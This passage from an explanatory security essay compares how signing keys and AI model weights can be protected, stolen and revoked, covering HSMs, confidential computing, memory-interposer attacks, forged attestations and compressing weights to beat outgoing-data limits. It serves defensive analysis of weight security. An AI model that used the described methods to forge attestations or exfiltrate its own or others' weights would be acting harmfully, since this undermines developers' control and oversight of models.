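A state can also protect a secret by limiting how it uses it. During the Second World War, Britain read much of Germany's encrypted radio traffic. Before attacking a supply convoy it had found this way, it often sent a reconnaissance aircraft so that the crew would see it and think it had found them. German officers investigated their losses several times but kept trusting their Enigma cipher machines. The public did not learn the full story until the 1970s.

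Thieves could use stolen weights with similar restraint. A small team could use a model to look for software flaws or analyse documents on a few machines in a government building that already ran other models. The objection is therefore strong for a theft that leads to a mass-market product, but much weaker for a secret programme with a few dozen staff. The developer cannot count on finding out soon enough to limit the harm in either case.

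### No publicly confirmed theft by a state

By autumn 2026, no government or AI developer had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. The agencies' accusations in September were about distillation through the models' own services, which does not require a copy of the weights. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files, but the files were about the chips and software in Google's data centres.

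The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety for weights than for a signing key, because theft of weights is less likely to become public than misuse of a key. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but invented ones can illustrate the difference. Suppose that, before looking at the public record, someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state has stolen a particular secret. If the secret is a signing key whose misuse would become public four times out of five, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 5 percent. For a set of weights whose theft would become public only one time in five, it should lower the estimate only to about 17 percent.

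## Revocation and rotation, and why stolen weights cannot be recalled

An owner who learns that somebody has copied a signing key can revoke it and start signing with a new one. The thief can still sign with the old key, but those signatures are useless once every verifier rejects them.

### How a browser finds out that a certificate is cancelled

Suppose a thief copies the private key of a bank's website, whose certificate has the serial number 5512. The CA can add 5512 to its revocation list, which browsers download from time to time. A browser that visits the bank's site can also look up 5512 through OCSP, the online status check, and the CA's server returns "revoked".

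If the thief has the CA's own key, browser makers have to remove the CA's root from their trust stores, which cancels every certificate under it. Even if nobody acts, the bank's certificate expires on the date written in it.

A revocation list is only as up to date as the browser's last download. The online check was supposed to give a current answer, but software often accepted the certificate if no answer came, a problem Helme calls soft-fail in *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025*. Browser makers allowed this because requiring an answer would have locked users out of working websites whenever a CA's status server went down. Those servers were notoriously overloaded and unstable, according to heise online's *Schedule published*.

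But soft-fail gives little protection against a thief who can intercept traffic. To use the bank's key, the thief has to divert the victim's connection to a false server. A thief who can do that can usually also block the browser's revocation check with the CA, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

Engineers tried to repair this with stapling, in which the website fetches a recent signed status from the CA and sends it with its certificate. A thief's server could leave the status out, so engineers added Must-Staple, a mark in the certificate meaning that browsers should reject it if no status is attached. Few websites wanted it. Helme explains that it made a site's availability depend on a CA server the site's owner did not control.

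Online checks also told the CA which website someone at a particular IP address was visiting. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, mainly for this reason. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, adds that the service had used considerable resources, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak earlier that year. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only in lists. Its *Intent to End OCSP Service* had said that the change would not affect websites or their visitors, but might affect some non-browser software.

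### Certificates that expire in 47 days

Expiry needs no list or status server because the browser just compares the date in the certificate with its own clock. In April 2025 the industry decided to rely on expiry much more. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that revocation fails partly because several parties must all act. The Forum's rules already required CAs to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances, but CAs did not always meet revocation deadlines, even when it was clear which certificates they had to revoke.

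Twenty-five CAs voted for the ballot, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted for it. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025) gives the dates on which the limits change:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime of a website certificate |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
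| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Hicks's *47-Day TLS Certificates* reports that the first reduction took effect on schedule. Each limit applies only to new certificates, so one issued for 398 days on 14 March 2026 can remain valid until mid-April 2027. By 2029 a website will need at least eight certificates a year, which is hard to manage without automatic renewal. CAs will also have to check more often that an applicant controls the website's name. The old rules let them reuse a check for 398 days, and that limit will eventually fall to 10 days.

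Ristić (2025) recalls in *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* that CAs had already refused to accept shorter lifetimes voluntarily in 2020, and Apple imposed the 398-day limit by itself. CAs had to comply because so many people used Apple's products. A CA can still sign a ten-year certificate, but its customers will not pay for one that iPhones reject.

The DigiNotar case suggests how much the 47-day limit would help. The false Google certificate dated from 10 July 2011 and was valid for two years. With a 47-day limit, it would have expired on 26 August, two days before a Gmail user in Iran reported it. By then the large-scale attack had been running for about three weeks. The limit would have ended the attack even if nobody had noticed it, but most of the victims would already have encountered the false certificate. An attacker who knew about the limit might also have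 started sooner.

When a certificate expires, the key pair behind it doesn't change. If the bank puts its old public key into its next certificate, the thief's copy of the private key works again. Shorter certificate lifetimes therefore protect the bank against a stolen key only if it generates a new key at each renewal.

### Cleaning up after DigiNotar, RSA, Microsoft and Gemalto

How quickly an owner can cancel a stolen or misused secret depends largely on who controls the systems that check it. Microsoft ran the servers that accepted the forged tokens, while RSA and Gemalto had put their secrets into millions of SecurID devices and SIM cards that belonged to other people.

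| Company | What cancelling required | Time | Known cost | What the thief kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Browser makers removing its roots | Nearly six weeks from detection to revoking the Google certificate; removal of the roots within weeks of that | The whole company | Any email and passwords already intercepted |
| RSA | Customers replacing their tokens | Nearly three months from detection to the offer of replacements | $66.3 million charge in one quarter | Working data for any token not replaced |
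| Microsoft | Microsoft changing its own servers | Eight days from the State Department's alert | Not published | About 60,000 State Department emails, and other victims' mail |
| Gemalto | Phone companies replacing SIM cards | No general recall | Not published | The means to decrypt recorded calls, for any keys taken |

DigiNotar could not cancel the false certificates and keep the rest. Hoogstraaten and colleagues warned that its software might have been able to produce a false certificate that matched a genuine one, including its serial number and dates, except for the public key. A revocation list identifies certificates by serial number, so it could not have distinguished the two. Industry standards therefore required DigiNotar to revoke every certificate from the affected CAs, and software makers to remove those CAs from their trust lists. This also affected customers who had done nothing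 wrong, including Dutch government services. On 3 September 2011, a director acting for the Dutch state took charge of DigiNotar's operations. The effects of revoking genuine certificates varied so much that they had to be assessed case by case.

Accounts differ on how many tokens RSA offered to replace. Good Enough Security, a blog, wrote that RSA would replace all of its roughly 40 million tokens. But Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID* describes an offer to high-risk customers, and SiliconANGLE's *EMC Layout on Compromised RSA Amounted to $66 Million* (2011) mentions replacements for companies that asked. The financial results of EMC, RSA's parent company, fit a partial replacement better. EMC (2011) reported a special charge of $66.3 million before tax for the second quarter of 2011. Spread over 40 million tokens, that is about $1.66 each, and the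 charge also covered investigating the attack, strengthening RSA's systems and monitoring transactions.

The charge does not cover the full cost of the theft because it leaves out spending in the first quarter, when the investigation began (Schwartz, 2011, *RSA SecurID Breach Cost $66 Million*). However, EMC's forecast for 2012, reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *EMC*, lists what appears to be $18 million left over from the reserve. RSA could afford the expense, since its revenue that quarter was $196 million, 13 percent more than a year earlier. Its customers could return to normal with new tokens, whereas DigiNotar had nothing to sell once browsers rejected its signature, and it went bankrupt.

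Microsoft's response was the fastest, and its customers did not have to install anything. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June 2023, but it also had to clear login credentials derived from the key that servers had stored. Waldman reported in *Microsoft still investigating stolen MSA key from email attacks* that Microsoft finished replacing the key on 29 June. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Microsoft also revoked all its earlier keys and issued new ones from updated systems.

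Eight days was quick for a company that did not yet understand the attack. But the Board found that Storm-0558 used that time to get into six more State Department accounts, between 21 and 24 June, while investigators were already working on the case. Microsoft (2023) announced that it had completed mitigation for all customers, which meant that the forged tokens no longer worked. Changing keys could not recover the email the intruders had already downloaded.

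Cancelling a SIM card's key is slower because the key is inside the card, so the phone company has to send the subscriber a new card and stop accepting the old one. Gemalto denied that the intelligence agencies had stolen keys on a massive scale, so there was no agreed list of subscribers who needed new cards. Even replacing every card would have protected only later calls.

### Boot Guard keys that a chip can't reject

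Some verifiers cannot be told to stop accepting a key. Boot Guard, a feature of many computers with Intel processors, is meant to stop altered firmware from running. (Firmware is the built-in software that starts a computer before Windows or another operating system loads.) When the computer is switched on, it works roughly as follows:

1. A small program signed by Intel hashes the manufacturer's public key and compares the result with a hash stored in the chip's fuses.
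2. It uses that key to check a signed file that identifies a second key.
3. It uses the second key to check another signed file, which contains the correct hash of the first block of firmware.
4. It hashes the firmware block and compares the two hashes.

The factory sets the fuses once, and nobody can change them afterwards. This prevents an attacker from substituting a different public key, but it also prevents the manufacturer from replacing a key that has leaked.

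In 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message broke into MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and published some of its files. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) reports that the files included private Boot Guard keys for 166 products and firmware signing keys for 57 products. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* puts the Boot Guard figure at 116 products. An attacker who has these keys and can write to an affected computer's firmware can install an altered version that Boot Guard accepts as genuine.

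Intel stressed that manufacturers generate these keys, which are not Intel's own signing keys, according to Decipher's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*. But a leak at one manufacturer can affect others. Binarly, which sells tools for checking firmware, had found a key from an earlier leak in devices from Intel and Supermicro. Binarly also searched MSI's published firmware for malicious changes and found none, so there is no sign that the intruders attacked MSI's customers through its updates.

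*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, a Binarly presentation (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025), confirmed that devices were still vulnerable to leaks from years before because the key's hash is fused into the chip. It also described a new leak, which Binarly learned of in March 2025, in which a firmware update package from the manufacturer Clevo contained private Boot Guard keys. Owners can make it harder for an attacker to write to the firmware, but they have to replace the hardware to get a chip that rejects the leaked key.

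### PKfail: a test key in hundreds of products

Secure Boot, a related protection, checks the software that the firmware starts, such as the first part of the operating system. It has a list of permitted signers and a list of forbidden software. A Platform Key controls who may change these lists.

American Megatrends (AMI), which writes firmware for many computer makers, supplied a test Platform Key with its sample code. Manufacturers were supposed to replace it with their own, and its certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". Many shipped it anyway. In January 2023 somebody published the private half of one such key on GitHub, in an encrypted file with a four-character password. Binarly's *PKfail* revealed the problem in 2024 and listed almost 900 affected devices. More than 10 percent of the firmware images in Binarly's collection used one of 22 untrusted test keys. The oldest of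 these images was from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024.

The leaked key lets an attacker run malicious software during startup and edit the forbidden list, which Secure Boot uses for revocation. A manufacturer could not safely rely on that list to deal with this theft, because the attacker could remove whatever the manufacturer added.

Unlike the hash in Boot Guard's fuses, the Platform Key is in rewritable memory, so the manufacturer can replace it with a firmware update. But the manufacturer has to produce an update for each affected model, and owners have to install it. The slides for Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) report that people had also found untrusted keys in cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines, whose operators may be slower to update than laptop owners. Matrosov and Pagani said in October 2025 that Binarly had detected almost no vulnerable firmware that year.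 This suggests that manufacturers have largely stopped shipping the test keys, but it is weaker evidence about machines already in use.

The forbidden list can fail even when nobody has tampered with it. In July 2024 Microsoft published an update to block software that could bypass Secure Boot. The industry body that maintained the shared list left out the change, so for about six months many devices that did not get their updates from Microsoft kept accepting software publicly known to be unsafe.

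### Weights work without a verifier

A signing key works only while verifiers accept it. Browser makers could stop trusting DigiNotar, and Microsoft could stop accepting its 2016 key. Boot Guard's chips have no way to stop accepting a key, so the MSI leak will matter for as long as the affected computers are in use.

Model weights work whether or not anyone else accepts them, so publishing a list of stolen models would not stop a thief from using one. An expiry date in the file would not help either, because the thief could use software that ignored it. Even an attacker with MSI's keys has to find an affected computer, whereas someone who steals weights can run them on their own hardware.

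A developer can still try to reduce the value of the stolen copy, or make it harder to run.

### Releasing a better model

Retraining a model changes only the developer's own copy, so it cannot replace stolen weights the way rotation replaces a stolen key with a new one. If the developer finds a dangerous ability and trains the model to refuse requests for it, the stolen copy stays unchanged.

A successor can make the stolen model less valuable by comparison, but the thief keeps the abilities it gained. Suppose a rival is a year behind the developer and both improve at the same pace. On 1 January the rival steals the developer's newest model, which closes the gap. On 1 July the developer releases a better one, which puts the rival half a year behind. Without the theft, the rival would not have had a model as good as the stolen one until the following January, so it still gets those abilities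 a year early.

How much a better successor reduces the value of a stolen model depends on what the thief wants. A company selling access to the stolen model may lose customers to the better one. A criminal using it to write fraudulent emails needs it only to be good enough. A spy looking for software flaws falls between the two, because defenders with the successor may find and repair the same flaws first. Those repairs protect only people who install them, and PKfail shows that some devices can go a long time without one.

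The thief can improve the stolen model with further training, whereas a revoked key never becomes useful again. Developing a successor model also costs far more than generating a new key, which takes a computer seconds. If the developer does not know how the thief got in, the successor may be stolen the same way. Rushing its release could also leave less time to test it for dangerous abilities.

### Legal limits and restrictions on chips

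A court can order a company to stop using stolen weights, and prosecutors can charge the people who took them. Legal action could work well against a business with offices, customers and bank accounts in countries that enforce such orders, but it would do little against a foreign intelligence service or a small group that nobody has identified.

A developer can also ask websites to delete published copies, but anyone who has already downloaded one can keep it. The AMI test key, for example, was public on GitHub for about six months before a copyright complaint in June 2023 led to its removal. Removing a model from a popular website would make it harder for casual users to find, but every other copy would still work.

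Governments can limit how much a thief can do with stolen weights at once by restricting exports of the chips that run large models. Suppose one server can run the stolen model for 20 analysts, and export controls leave the thief with 50 servers. Those servers could support 1,000 analysts, but not a public service with millions of users. Training a comparable model from scratch would take far more computing power than running it, so the same controls could stop a rival from building a model and still let it use a stolen one.

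A stricter approach would be to make chips that run only models with an approved signature. The chips would then act as a verifier for weights, so the authorities could revoke permission for a stolen model. But the signature check would have to be in the chips before the theft, and the thief could use older chips or ones from a manufacturer that left the check out. A thief could easily evade a list of forbidden models by changing the weights slightly, which would change their hash. A list of permitted models would be harder to evade, but it would block every legitimate model that nobody had submitted for approval.

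The signature check would also require protecting another signing key, the one used to approve models. If that key leaked, thieves could approve their own models. If its public half were burned into the chips' fuses, as with Boot Guard, nobody could replace the key.

None of these measures takes the weights away from the thief, but the developer has an identical copy. It can use that copy to test what the model could do for an attacker and to look for software flaws, then warn the people who need to fix them. This depends on learning of the theft early and knowing which version the thief took.

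## Why weights cannot be kept like a rarely used key

Nobody can revoke stolen weights, so a developer has even more reason to lock them away than the owner of a root key does. IANA can keep its root key in a safe because the key is tiny and seldom needed. A developer can't store the weights behind a public AI service that way, because they are enormous and in use all day.

### A trillion numbers

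Developers who keep their weights secret rarely say how large the files are, but Mistral has published the size of its Large 4 model along with the weights. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the weights have been free to download since 29 October 2026. Secret models may well be as large, and RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights fill terabytes.

According to Mistral (2026), Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up 1.05 terabytes. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, so the weights are about 33 billion times as large.

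The model uses only some of its parameters for each token. It contains 128 sub-networks called experts, and at each step it uses four of them plus one that is always active. Each token therefore involves about 52 billion parameters, or 52 gigabytes. (Gerke's *Large 4* gives the figure at launch as 49 billion.) The experts used change from token to token, so the machines have to keep all 1.05 terabytes ready.

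IANA activates the root key in about four ceremonies a year. If each kept the key active for three hours, it would be active for 12 of the year's 8,760 hours, while the weights of a public model are active for nearly all of them. A 500-token answer takes 500 passes through the weights, and IANA would need 125 years to activate its key that many times at four ceremonies a year.

### The limits of a commercial HSM

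Thales, which also made IANA's newest modules, sells the Luna 7, a network HSM it describes as the fastest on the market. The top model has up to 64 megabytes of memory, according to the July 2026 data sheet *Luna Network HSM 7*. Just storing Large 4 would take more than 16,000 of these modules.

The top model had 32 megabytes of memory in the data sheet from Thales (2020). If memory kept doubling every six years, one module could hold Large 4 in about 84 years. Thales could presumably add memory much faster, but its customers have little need for it, because 64 megabytes would hold two million 256-bit keys if the module stored nothing else.

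A module could keep the weights encrypted outside itself, as some early HSMs did with keys, but it would have to load 52 gigabytes for each token. The Luna's fastest network option has two 10-gigabit ports, which together carry at most 2.5 gigabytes a second. Loading the weights for one token would take about 21 seconds, and a 500-token answer would take nearly three hours, even if decryption and arithmetic took no time. Graphics processors can run such a model because their own memory supplies data about a thousand times faster.

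The Luna lets customers run their own code inside it, so a company could in principle put a very small model there. At one byte per parameter, the model could have at most 64 million parameters, about one sixteen-thousandth as many as Large 4.

An HSM can still hold the key that encrypts stored weights, which makes a stolen disk useless. But the servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

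### Readable weights on thousands of processors

A hardware security module (HSM) can make a signature by itself, but all the examples in Mistral's instructions for Large 4 use eight graphics processors, according to news.at. Each processor would hold about 130 gigabytes of weights, which must be in readable form for its calculations.

A busy service needs many copies of the weights. Suppose that eight processors hold one copy and can serve 500 people at once, and that a million people use the service at the busiest time. The company would need 2,000 copies on 16,000 processors, while IANA keeps its root key in a few hardware security modules at two sites.

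The weights are also spread over many machines before a model has any customers. Gerke reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 graphics processors.

Staff may also have copies of the weights. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a May talk on protecting data centres and weights, that AI developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She co-leads an industry group working towards the highest of RAND's five security levels, but she named no companies and gave no figures. She expected the practice to decline.

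### Why a quorum cannot approve each answer

IANA's officers can approve three months of signatures in one day because Verisign knows in advance which keys it will use. An AI company doesn't know what its users will ask next quarter, so its staff would have to approve each answer as it came. Mistral charges $2.10 for a million output tokens, or about a tenth of a cent for a 500-token answer, which would not pay for one person to glance at it, let alone three.

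The approvers would also have little to check an answer against. The witnesses at a ceremony know what the HSM is supposed to sign, but an AI model's answer could be almost any text. An intruder could hide stolen data in ordinary-looking answers, and a service with millions of users can't treat every answer as suspicious.

People can instead approve the software that uses the weights. RAND recommends that at least two people approve every change to sensitive code. To resist capable state attackers, it also recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect, so that other staff have time to notice and block it. Once approved, the software can use the weights without a person approving each use. An intruder who controls the software can therefore use the weights too, much as an intruder could use DigiNotar's keys when staff left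 the smartcards in.

### Researchers who need to change and inspect the weights

The owner of a signing key has no reason to look at it, and changing even one digit would make it useless. But AI researchers improve a model by changing its weights, and some also study the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces its answers (interpretability research). Anyone with full access to the weights can copy them, and RAND notes that popular software for interpretability research and for finding faults in models gives its users that access.

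RAND suggests three ways to let researchers work without giving them a file they can take away:

- They use only commands that the security team has reviewed. For further training, one command could run data through the model and return the result, and another could calculate how to change the input to improve that result.
- They run any code they like on a secure server, but the server limits how much data can leave.
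- They work freely on computers with no outside connections, in a room where guards stop anyone from bringing in or removing electronic storage.

The reviewed commands carry the same danger as an HSM's commands, because a command that is harmless once can become harmful when repeated. RAND gives the example of a command that returns a single weight. A program could run it repeatedly to collect them all. Researchers also like to choose their own loss function, the score that training tries to reduce. A dishonest researcher could define the score as the value of the first weight, read the result, and then do the same for the second.

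The isolated room most resembles a signing ceremony and would suit interpretability research, but RAND says it costs more and is harder to offer to many people. RAND proposes allowing up to 50 people to use such a room and up to 100 to use the server with limited output.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company drastically cut the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks. Thiergart said that the extreme separation of information in US government secret programmes would reduce productivity too much at AI companies. Neither side offered measurements. The trade-off hardly arises for a root key, because IANA's crypto officers can do their whole job without seeing the key.

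### Login keys, which are small but always in use

A cloud provider's login keys show which of these problems come from constant use and which from size. The provider signs tokens all day, so it can't lock the keys in a safe. But the keys are small, and one Luna module can make 10,000 signatures a second with a common type of RSA key. A provider that issues a million tokens a second needs about 100 modules.

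The Cyber Safety Review Board accepted that traditional HSMs "may not be viable" in some situations and at some scales. It still thought providers should keep keys on isolated systems and release them as little as possible. Microsoft's later changes to its signing systems followed this approach.

A provider can also keep its most powerful keys off busy servers. According to the Board, Amazon's cloud service derives narrow signing keys from each customer's main key, and each signature can authorise only one specific action. A thief who stole a narrow key would therefore gain much less than one who stole the main key.

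A developer can't derive a narrow set of weights that gives the same answers as the full model. It could run a smaller model, which would be less harmful to lose but also less capable. It could divide the weights among several machines, but an intruder who controlled the coordinating software might reach every part. Even one part may be valuable, since RAND warns that as little as a quarter of the weights of a mixture-of-experts model might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

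### Models that can be kept in a safe

AI developers don't use all their weights every day. They can take offline their retired models, old checkpoints and models they have decided not to release, and 1.05 terabytes fits on a single ordinary drive. The table compares these weights with the other secrets.

| Secret | Use | Can it stay switched off in a safe? | Does it fit in a commercial HSM? |
|---|---|---|---|
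| Root key | A few hours, about four times a year | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud login key | All day | No | Yes, but HSMs may be too slow at some scales |
| Weights of a public model | All day | No | No |
| Weights of a retired model | Rarely or never | Yes | No, but their encryption key does |

A developer could encrypt a retired model, store it on a drive in one safe, and split the encryption key among several people, as IANA does with the master key for its backups. The small key would then protect the large file, so the developer could use most of the methods that protect a root key.

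Encryption would also help with forgotten backups, because destroying the key would make every copy encrypted with it unreadable. Any copy that somebody had already decrypted would remain readable.

For its highest security level, RAND recommends keeping all weights that are not being used to serve users on a completely isolated network. It also says there should be no way to recover a lost encryption key, so losing the key would mean losing the weights. A developer could accept that risk more easily for an old checkpoint than for a model it might need again.

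Offline storage is least practical for the models a thief is likely to want most. Before releasing a new model, staff train it further, test it and may use it in their own work. After the release, customers need it all day, and some may keep using it for years. A model the developer withholds as too dangerous is a better candidate for offline storage, since it has no customers and could be very valuable to a thief. Researchers could still study it in an isolated room.

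Thiergart listed it as an open question whether a developer could keep running public models for users at all under RAND's highest level of security.

### Approving copies and limiting sites

People can't approve every use of the weights, but they can approve every new copy, because staff need to make copies far less often. RAND recommends that several people approve each full copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. It also recommends that no more than 20 people be able to make one.

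A service may need to start more copies quickly when demand rises, so RAND allows managers to approve a set number in advance. If they approved 1,000 copies for a data centre, the software could start and stop those copies as needed but would not make any more.

RAND also recommends storing weights in a few centrally managed places and preventing employees from making their own copies. A global service may still need more sites than IANA's two.

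An inventory is easier to keep when there are few authorised copies. RAND suggests that companies either prevent unauthorised copying or regularly search their networks for stray copies. They should record access in a log that people can add to but not edit, unlike DigiNotar's server logs. A company can also leave a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server and set an alarm to go off if anyone opens it, although many experts doubt that such traps work.

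These recommendations rest largely on interviews with experts, not on tests of what stops thieves. RAND places central storage and approval of copies at the third of its five levels. Thiergart's own informal estimate in May 2025 was that most leading developers were only just finishing the second level.

Approval rules apply to people who copy the weights through the company's official system. An intruder who takes over a machine running the model may be able to read the weights in its memory and send them out without approval.

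## Extending the non-exportable design to weights

To stop that intruder, a developer would need a whole cluster to work like an HSM, so that weights go in and only answers come out. Engineers have built or proposed most of the parts of such a cluster, and each part blocks some of the ways a thief could steal the weights.

### Encrypting the stored file

The US National Security Agency and CISA advise organisations to encrypt stored weights and keep the encryption key in an HSM. An HSM is far too slow to decrypt a terabyte, so a typical system encrypts the weights with an ordinary key, encrypts that key with a second key that never leaves the HSM, and stores the encrypted key next to the weights. To start the model, a server logs in to the HSM, sends it the encrypted key and gets back the decrypted key.

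Encrypting the weights with a key that only an HSM can unwrap makes a stolen drive or backup useless, but an intruder on the server running the model can copy the decrypted weights from memory. The intruder could also use the server's login to have the HSM unwrap the key, much as DigiNotar's intruder had an HSM sign certificates.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Confidential computing, which Microsoft now uses for signing login tokens, extends the encryption to a virtual machine's memory so that its host cannot read it. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes how a developer can use this to run a model on somebody else's machines:

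1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the host, along with a virtual machine containing the software that will run the model.
2. The host starts the virtual machine, and the hardware hashes the software as it loads.
3. The hardware produces an attestation, which is a signed statement of what it is running.
4. A key-release service compares the attestation with the developer's list of approved software. If they match, it sends the decryption key to the virtual machine.
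5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.

If the host adds a line of code to the approved software that copies the weights to a disk, the software's hash no longer matches the approved one, and the service withholds the key. A developer who stops trusting a host can also refuse to release the key the next time the machine starts. That comes close to revocation, as long as nobody has already copied the readable weights.

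Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that protecting the main processor is not enough, because the weights also pass through the memory of the graphics processors. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips extend the protection to as many as eight linked graphics processors, the number that Mistral's examples use for one copy of Large 4. NVIDIA claims that inference with this protection runs at 98 percent of its normal speed in the best case.

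The software inside the protected memory still works on unencrypted weights, according to Irregular, a security company that published a paper with Anthropic. An attacker who finds a bug in that software may get all the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says its design does not cover vulnerable inference code, side channels, physical attacks or a compromised administrator of the key-release service. Ledger's researchers took over an HSM through bugs in the code that handled its commands. An inference server probably runs much more code than an HSM, and it takes requests from the public.

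### Who runs models this way in 2026

In June 2026 Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute, its system for AI requests that an iPhone passes to a server, would run outside Apple's data centres for the first time. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of hardware protection: NVIDIA's on the graphics processors, Intel's on the main processors, and a Google security chip. According to NVIDIA, Apple and Google built the models together, using the technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple's main concern is its users' privacy, but the same protections should also prevent the host's staff from accessing the weights.

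NVIDIA also says confidential computing lets Google's customers run Gemini in their own data centres. Cohere, a smaller developer, sells access to models in confidential virtual machines. NVIDIA now publishes a complete design for leading developers who want to put their models on customers' premises without exposing the weights.

How the largest public services run is less clear. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the technique as a way to secure its weights and its users' data, but announces a research paper rather than a change to how Claude runs. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, lists Apple, Google and Meta as having such systems in production and includes a guess that OpenAI and Anthropic are building them.

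Weights are harder to protect this way when a developer runs them on chips from several manufacturers. The commentator elsiejang1 reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's own AI chips did not yet support confidential computing, and that Anthropic uses those chips as well as Amazon's and NVIDIA's. If only one manufacturer's chips protect the weights, a thief can target a copy on another manufacturer's chips.

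### Cheap attacks on encrypted memory

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on the processors that confidential computing relies on. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the computer. The Battering RAM interposer cost less than 50 euros to build, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) attributes WireTap to Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Battering RAM and WireTap work on DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail, published that October, works on the DDR5 memory in newer servers.

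WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory location into the same text. Suppose a program stores either YES or NO at one location, and an observer sees either QX or RB there. The observer can't decrypt these, but if they know the answer was YES once when they saw QX, they can read that location from then on. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary of such matches and used it to extract a key from a fully updated machine. Intel's attestations depend on that key.

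With that key, they could sign false attestations for unprotected computers. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting another computer's attestation as their own. A thief who had stolen a signing key could use the same method to steal weights. The key-release service would check the forged attestation, find a valid signature and send the model's decryption key to an unprotected machine.

The attacker needs to open the server and control its operating system, but doesn't need much money. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its technology is not designed to resist such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states the same position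 and adds that AMD plans no fix.

An ordinary server lacks the tamper sensors that make an HSM erase its keys, so its owner has to rely on guards, locked cages and cameras. That may be adequate in the developer's own building, but not on a customer's premises, where the people the developer wants to keep out hold the keys to the cage. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors whose location they know.

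Locking servers in a cage does not stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors.

### Limits on outgoing data

An intruder who can read the weights still has to get them out of the building, and their size helps the defender by slowing the transfer. Large 4's 1.05 terabytes take about 23 hours to send at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) and 97 days at 1 Mbit/s. A 256-bit key takes less than a thousandth of a second even at 1 Mbit/s.

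A developer could put a device between the cluster and the internet that limits outgoing data to the rate customers need, which is very low for text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. A 1 Mbit/s connection can carry that for 360,000 people, if their requests are spread evenly over the day. A service with 100 million users would need nearly 280 Mbit/s, enough to send all of Large 4 in about eight and a half hours.

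Images make the limit much looser, because one picture a day multiplies each user's data by about 50. Brown and colleagues suggest producing images and speech on separate machines, so that the connection from the language model carries only text.

The limit also has to cover the whole site. If each of 10,000 servers could send 1 Mbit/s, an intruder who controlled them all could take a different part of the weights from each and finish in 14 minutes.

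### Compressing the weights before stealing them

Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed model has to work quickly. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can accept a damaged copy and spend time repairing it later. Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each with the nearest entry in a short list. For example, the pairs (0.9, 2.1) and (1.1, 1.9) might both become (1, 2), so the thief sends only that entry's number. The method then compresses the remaining errors the same way. After the theft, further training restores much of the model's ability.

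They measured the results in bits per parameter. The table applies their figures to Large 4, which starts at 8 bits.

| Bits per parameter | Size | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (uncompressed) | 1,050 GB | 23 hours | 97 days |
| 3.01 | 395 GB | 9 hours | 37 days |
| 1.15 | 151 GB | 3.4 hours | 14 days |
| 0.1 | 13 GB | 18 minutes | 29 hours |

The evidence gets weaker further down the table. At 1.15 bits, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, down from 56.5 before compression. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell further, from 70.5 to 65.5 at 3.01 bits and to 48.5 at 1.52 bits. They repaired that model with only 50 million tokens of training, against a billion for the smaller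 one, so the comparison does not show that larger models are harder to compress.

Brown and colleagues think larger models may be easier to compress. They compressed Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per parameter and found that the restored weights were still close to the originals. But they did not fully test what the compressed model could do, so the last row of the table is speculative.

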